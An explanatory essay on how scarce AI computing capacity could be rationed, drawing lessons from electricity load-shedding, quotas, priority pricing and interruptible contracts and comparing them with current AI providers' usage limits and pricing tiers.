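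Some AI services can't be backed up at any price. People who use an AI companion can save their conversations, but another model that reads them will still have a different personality. They can keep the original model only if the company releases its weights.

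## How should scarce AI capacity be shared out?

Anyone who doesn't run an AI model on their own computer shares a provider's chips with other customers. When there aren't enough chips, the provider has to decide who waits. Electricity companies have tried five main ways of making this kind of decision.

| Method | How it works | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating cuts | Each group loses supply in turn | Simple, and spreads the hours evenly | Stops urgent and trivial uses alike |
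| Quotas | Each customer gets a fixed amount | Customers drop whatever matters least to them | Past use is a poor guide to need |
| Higher prices at busy hours | Supply costs more when demand peaks | Moves work that can wait | Hurts people who are poor or can't change their hours |
| Priority lists | Someone decides who loses supply last | Can save lives | Lists grow, and influence gets people onto them |
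| Interruptible contracts | Customers accept cuts in return for a discount | The customers who lose least volunteer | Some sign up expecting never to lose supply |

Utilities often use rotating cuts because they can only switch off a whole street at a time. An AI provider can slow the service a little for everyone or move users to a smaller model, so it rarely has to cut anyone off completely. But a phone bot that takes 20 seconds to reply is about as useless as one that doesn't reply, so in a severe shortage it would be better to serve half the callers properly and send the rest to a person.

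### Stages, timetables and notice

South Africa's load-shedding timetable, published long in advance, lists the hours each block would lose power at each stage. Eskom announces the stage later, sometimes only hours before the cuts begin. At stage 1, a block typically loses power three times in four days, for two hours each time. This rises to six times at stage 2 and 12 at stage 4, which leaves the block without power for a quarter of the time. A hairdresser who knows that stage 4 would mean no power from ten until noon on Tuesday can keep those hours for haircuts that don't need a dryer.

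Swedish households value advance notice of power cuts about as highly as the Cameroonian firms mentioned earlier. In *Willingness to Pay among Swedish Households to Avoid Power Outages*, Carlsson and Martinsson (2007) found that households said they would pay about a quarter less to avoid a four-hour cut if they knew it was coming. Both studies rely on what people said rather than on measured losses. Notice can be worth far more to a business that can move its working hours, like the furniture workshop, but it is worth little if the utility ignores its timetable, as Accra's did.

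### Brazil's quotas

Brazil got through a severe electricity shortage in 2001 without rolling blackouts. Drought had depleted the reservoirs that supplied most of its power, so from June the government told most households in the affected regions to use 20% less than they had in mid-2000. Those who went over their quota paid more and risked being cut off for several days, while those who stayed well under it could earn a bonus. The smallest users didn't have to cut back. The quotas ended in February 2002.

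The south of the country had enough water and no quotas, so researchers could compare it with the rationed areas. Household electricity use under the programme fell by roughly a quarter during the crisis. Costa and Gerard (2021), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, found that about half of the reduction the programme caused remained a decade later. The lasting reduction seems to come more from families keeping their new habits than from buying efficient appliances.

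AI users may be able to make similar savings. Heim told Scientific American that people use powerful models inefficiently, and compared this to "asking Albert Einstein how to open a bottle of wine". A user who learns during a shortage to send easy questions to a small model might keep doing so afterwards.

But Brazil's method of setting quotas would work badly for AI. Even in Brazil, it penalised thrifty families, who had no waste to cut and so had to give up something useful. AI use also changes much faster than electricity use. Traffic through OpenAI's API grew two and a half times in six months, so a quota of 80% of last year's use would severely restrict a growing firm but barely affect a shrinking one. AI companies mostly avoid this problem by giving everyone on the same plan the same allowance.

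### Choosing a place in the queue

In *Priority Service*, Chao and Wilson (1987) proposed letting customers choose how reliable their supply should be. The supplier offers several levels of priority at different prices and, in a shortage, serves customers with the highest priority first.

Suppose an AI provider has three customers and enough capacity for all three on 60% of days, for two on 30% and for only one on 10%. It serves them in a fixed order, so the first customer always gets service, the second gets it on 90% of days and the third on 60%. Each customer pays a daily fee whether or not it gets service that day.

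| Customer | Value of a day's service | Place chosen | Daily fee | Average daily gain | Gain if the provider chose at random and charged $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy phone line | $100 | First | $14 | $86 | $75.33 |
| Design studio | $40 | Second | $8 | $28 | $25.33 |
| Student transcribing old letters | $10 | Third | $2 | $4 | $0.33 |

The studio could pay $6 more for first place, but ten extra days of service in every hundred are worth only $4 a day to it. They are worth $10 a day to the pharmacy, so the pharmacy pays. Nobody has to prove that their work is important, and the provider collects $24 a day either way. All three customers do better than they would in a lottery that gave each of them service on 83% of days. Chao and Wilson also showed that a few classes of service can capture most of the benefit of a price that changes constantly with supply.

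Like any scheme based on willingness to pay, this one can put poor customers last, no matter how much they need the service. Customers also have to know the odds, or the studio can't choose sensibly between first and second place.

An interruptible contract is a simple version of the same idea, with two places in the queue. The two Indian plants described earlier, one with a generator and one without, show why such contracts did well in the simulations by Allcott and colleagues. If the plants are equally large and the one with the generator takes both sets of cuts, its costs rise by 1.4% instead of 0.7%, but the other plant avoids losing 7% of its output. The extra 0.7% equals 14% of the generator owner's electricity bill, so the owner would gain from volunteering if the discount were more than 14%.

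Customers who get a discount for agreeing to interruptions don't always comply. Large Californian companies took such a discount for years while interruptions were rare. When the state ran short of power in 2000 and 2001, utilities repeatedly asked them to switch off, and many refused or tried to leave the scheme.

### How AI companies ration now

The Chinese company DeepSeek charges twice as much during busy hours. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) likens this to how electricity markets work. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines the busy hours as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is the Beijing working day minus lunch. Someone who works nine to five on US Eastern time never pays the peak rate. Providers can send requests overseas to idle chips, whereas electricity mostly has to come from the same continent.

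DeepSeek (2026) presented the off-peak rate as a 50% saving that would help customers schedule their work. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the new peak rates were more than four times the old prices, so even the off-peak rates more than doubled. A newer model launched in September also charges half as much for off-peak output, at 60 cents per million tokens compared with $1.20 at peak (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

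Anthropic's peak-hour limits in the spring were a version of this. They applied from 8am to 2pm Eastern on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. The company has since dropped them for individual subscribers and relies on limits that reset every five hours and every week. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* gave these terms at the end of November 2026:

| Claude plan | Monthly price | Weekly allowance | Five-hour limit | Priority at busy times |
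|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | Yes | No |
| Pro | $20 | More than Free | Yes | No |
| Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | Yes, 5 times Pro | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro | None for verified accounts | Yes |

Allowances on the paid plans rise in proportion to the monthly price, so heavy users get no bulk discount. They do get a better place in the queue and easier access to Fable, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Max subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits to use it. Anthropic removed Ultra's five-hour limit only on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), and some newer accounts keep the limit until Anthropic has checked them for fraud.

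OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex in December. Bigger tasks and more advanced models use up more of the allowance, and subscribers who run out can wait, upgrade or buy credits (OpenAI, *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*). Quick "Instant" chats don't count toward the allowance. Like Brazil's treatment of small electricity users, this exemption protects a basic level of service and rations the rest.

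Google comes closest to Chao and Wilson's scheme, because it lets software customers choose a class of service for each request. The top class, described in Google's *Priority inference*, costs 75–100% more than the standard one, and Google promises not to drop its requests. The Flex class, described in *Flex inference*, costs half the standard price, but Google may drop its requests when standard traffic surges. By default, Google limits each customer's priority traffic to 30% of its standard limit, so a firm can't mark all its work as urgent.

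Google describes the reliability of its classes in words such as "high" and "best-effort", without giving the probabilities a customer would need to choose between them. Its sample program for Flex customers resends a request at the standard rate after three failed attempts. If many customers copied the program, much of the traffic that Google had just shed would return at the busiest moment.

OpenAI used to sell something similar called "priority processing". In July it renamed the service Fast mode, and the main benefit is now speed. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, customers pay twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol and get answers up to two and a half times faster.

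### Who loses service first, and do they know?

Companies tend to cut off the customers who pay least. Google limited free access to Gemini 3 after demand surged in November 2025, Tech Brew reports. When Anthropic stopped OpenClaw from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, Cherny said the company was putting customers of its own products and API first, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*. This makes commercial sense, but it ignores what people were using the service for.

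AI companies could cut their own research first. Heim cited reports that about 60% of computing power went to research and development, not to serving users. A company with that split could give its users 25% more capacity by cutting research computing by a sixth. Much of this work can stop and restart, which makes it the AI industry's most obvious interruptible load. Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, told Fast Company Middle East that companies face a "super consequential" choice about how to use their chips. A company that cuts research risks falling behind its rivals, so it will be tempted to ration users instead.

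Software customers can usually tell when they have received a lower level of service. If a customer exceeds its priority limit, Google handles the extra requests at the standard level, charges the standard price and labels each response with the level it received. OpenAI does the same when a customer's Fast mode traffic grows too quickly.

Subscribers find it harder to tell what they are getting. In late November OpenAI emailed Codex users that they would reach their limits sooner, but the email gave no figures, according to Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*. The company said it had been undercounting some usage by mistake. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that users could now reach their limits up to 40% faster, which means getting up to 29% less work from the same allowance. *ChatGPT and Codex will share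 usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a new shared allowance without disclosing its size. Correcting an error is different from rationing, but subscribers who run out of tokens early can't tell which one is the cause.

Notice can also be confusing. In May, Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) said the increase would run until 19 August. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, describes planning heavy work around the weekly reset and learning only on 18 August that the higher limit would last longer. On 29 August, Anthropic announced a permanent 25% increase over the original limit, starting in mid-September. A limit of 100 had risen to 150 and would now fall to 125, a cut of 17%. Anthropic gave that figure,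 but Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the notice several times to see that it was bad news.

Silent cuts in quality are worse than smaller allowances, because users can't plan around cuts they don't know about. ChatGPT's Auto mode selects the model for each question, and Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default thinking setting in early 2026. When a chip shortage forces a switch to a weaker model, providers could notify users, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's safety filter blocks a request, and let them refuse the substitute. A shop's help desk would probably take a weaker model over an error message, while a lawyer checking a contract might prefer to wait.

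### When the grid cuts off the data centre

Data centres use so much electricity that they are becoming candidates for load-shedding. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must be able to reduce their demand when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to order blackouts. ERCOT can also tell sites with large backup generators to use them in an emergency. The law also provides for a voluntary scheme that pays large customers to use less power when given at least a day's notice.

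In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, the US energy department gave ERCOT emergency authority to call on backup generators at data centres as a last resort before blackouts. The same month, the board of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, set out a plan under which large new customers that don't bring their own power supply could lose grid power before others in a shortage.

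A data centre can keep serving users on its own generators until the fuel runs out, but the exhaust pollutes the air nearby. It can also reduce its power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power used by a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait while protecting urgent ones. The cluster was too small to show how a whole data centre would behave, but a provider would use the same method in a shortage of chips.

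The potential gain is large, because grids have spare capacity during most hours of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris and colleagues (2025) estimated that the US could connect 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours. Users would barely notice if AI companies made these cuts by pausing research. If companies paused chatbots instead, high electricity demand on a cold night in Houston could interrupt a help desk in Manchester that relies on them.

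### Should hospitals come first?

The argument for protecting hospitals and emergency services is that cuts to them cause losses that can't be deferred or compensated. A translation agency can finish its work tomorrow, but an emergency call handler who needs a translation can't wait. Allocating capacity by price doesn't solve this, because a public hospital may not be able to outbid a bank.

Every protected customer makes the cuts deeper for the rest. If supply falls 15% short of demand and protected customers account for 10% of it, everyone else loses 16.7%. If protected customers account for half of demand, everyone else loses 30%.

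Power rationing went badly in Texas during a winter storm in February 2021. Austin's utility had to cut so much demand that only the lines serving critical sites such as hospitals stayed on. It could no longer rotate the cuts, so some homes had no power for days while empty offices that shared lines with critical sites stayed lit. The state's list of critical sites also left out many of the gas facilities that supplied power stations, and cutting their power made the shortage worse.

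Priority lists are also open to political influence. Accra's politicians tended to live where the lights stayed on, and Indian governments sent extra power to constituencies they wanted to win. Something like a priority list for AI already exists. When Mythos 5 came back in June 2026, it went first to US organisations that the government had approved, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. There were security reasons for that order, but a company with political connections in Washington would have had good reason to lobby for a place.

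An AI provider can protect a much narrower list of tasks than a utility can, because it can distinguish one request from another. It could protect a hospital's emergency translation without protecting its newsletter software. Capping the list would also help. If protected tasks could never exceed 5% of capacity, the 15% shortage would make everyone else lose at most 15.8% of their usual share, and anyone who wanted to add a task to a full list would have to argue that it mattered more than one already there. Publishing the list and making every user reapply each year would make favours harder to hide.

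Protected users should still have to keep their own fallback, because priority access and reserved capacity help only when a provider is short of chips.
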